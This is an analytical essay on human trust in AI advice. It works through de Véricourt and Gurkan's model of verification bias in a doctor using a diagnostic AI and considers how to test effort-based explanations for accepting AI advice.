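In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model a doctor who may not learn how good an AI is, even after using it for many patients. She starts out not knowing whether the AI is better or worse than she is. For each patient, she forms her own opinion, sees the AI's, and decides whether to do a biopsy, making the best choice for that patient given what she believes. She finds out whether the AI was right only if she does the biopsy.

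Suppose 20% of patients have the disease. The doctor correctly diagnoses 85% of sick patients and 85% of healthy ones. A better machine would correctly diagnose 90% of each group, and a worse one 80%. The machine is the better one, and the doctor follows it for 100 patients. It flags 18 of the 20 sick patients and 8 of the 80 healthy ones.

A better machine flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, while a worse machine flags 80% and 20%. Each correct flag is therefore weak evidence that the machine is good, and each false alarm is much stronger evidence against it. Eighteen correct flags multiply the odds that the machine is the better kind by about 8, but eight false alarms divide them by 256. The doctor never learns that the machine was also right to clear 72 healthy patients, so she loses faith in it even though it is better than she is.

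Once her trust has fallen far enough, she goes back to her own judgement. She then does biopsies on some patients whom the machine cleared, so she also sees that it is right about healthy patients, and her trust recovers. She starts to follow it again and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the cycle never ends if the disease is rare enough, which with these numbers means that fewer than about 40% of patients have it. If the machine is the worse kind and the disease is common (above about 60%), the doctor may instead settle on the false belief that the machine is better, because most of the flags she checks are correct.

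These results do not depend on a prejudice against machines, as ESMT Berlin (2023) notes in its summary of the research. They also hold when the decision maker gives moderate extra weight to her own opinion. But if she counts the machine's errors more heavily than its successes, she can permanently mistake a better machine for a worse one.

The doctor isn't fully rational, though, because she ignores what she could learn from the patients she doesn't biopsy. A better machine clears 74 patients in 100 and a worse one 68, so she could learn something about the machine by counting how many it clears. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who used all of this information would eventually learn the truth. They attribute her failure to do so to verification bias, which means learning only from the cases one has verified.

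Saving effort could also lead to misplaced trust. A marketplace reviewer who stops examining photographs also stops noticing the AI's mistakes, and may come to think it is better than it is. Researchers who surveyed her would then find misplaced trust, although she originally stopped looking to save effort. Practice with feedback would correct her belief only if the feedback covered labels she had accepted without looking.

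### Whether an effort cost can explain anything

The most serious objection to the effort account is that it predicts nothing unless the effort cost is measured, because an unmeasured cost can be set to fit whatever people do. Suppose someone who is right 90% of the time accepts advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time. At a stake of 2, this is rational if her effort cost is at least 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. If she still accepts at a stake of 20, a defender can say that the cost must be at least 3. Timing her won't refute this, because the cost includes unpleasantness as well as time. And if she rejects an AI that is more accurate than she is, the defender can say that she enjoys the work, which makes the cost negative.

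One reply is that her effort cost shouldn't change when only the stake does. If she accepts the AI's answer at a stake of 2, her effort cost is at least 0.30, and if she solves the problem herself at a stake of 4, it is at most 0.60. She should therefore also solve it at a stake of 10, where accepting would require an effort cost of at least 1.50. If she accepts at 10, the account is wrong about her, unless she has grown tired or changed her mind about the AI.

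A better experiment would measure the cost of effort before a participant sees any advice, by finding the smallest payment for which she will label a photograph herself instead of clicking past it. Suppose that payment is 3 cents, and she correctly believes that she is right 90% of the time and the AI 80%. On the rational-choice account, she should then accept the AI's labels when the stake is below 30 cents and label the photographs herself when it is above. If she accepted the AI's labels at 50 cents, that would be evidence against the account.

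Agarwal and colleagues recorded time, clicks on a search link and reported use of outside sources, and all three fell when the AI was confident. These measures show how much effort people made but not how much they minded making it. Vasconcelos and colleagues came closer to measuring the latter by testing what people would give up for an explanation. But neither they nor Yu and colleagues used a person's own figures to predict that person's choices.

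There is good evidence that people adjust their effort to how much they might gain from it, but hardly any evidence that a measured effort cost predicts who will accept which advice. A convincing test would measure each person's effort cost and both beliefs in advance, then predict their choices at several stakes, once from the beliefs and effort cost together and once from the beliefs alone. Only the predictions that include effort cost could be right about Ben, who accepts advice from an AI that he knows is worse than he is. The two sets of predictions would agree about Anna, and both would be wrong about Clara.
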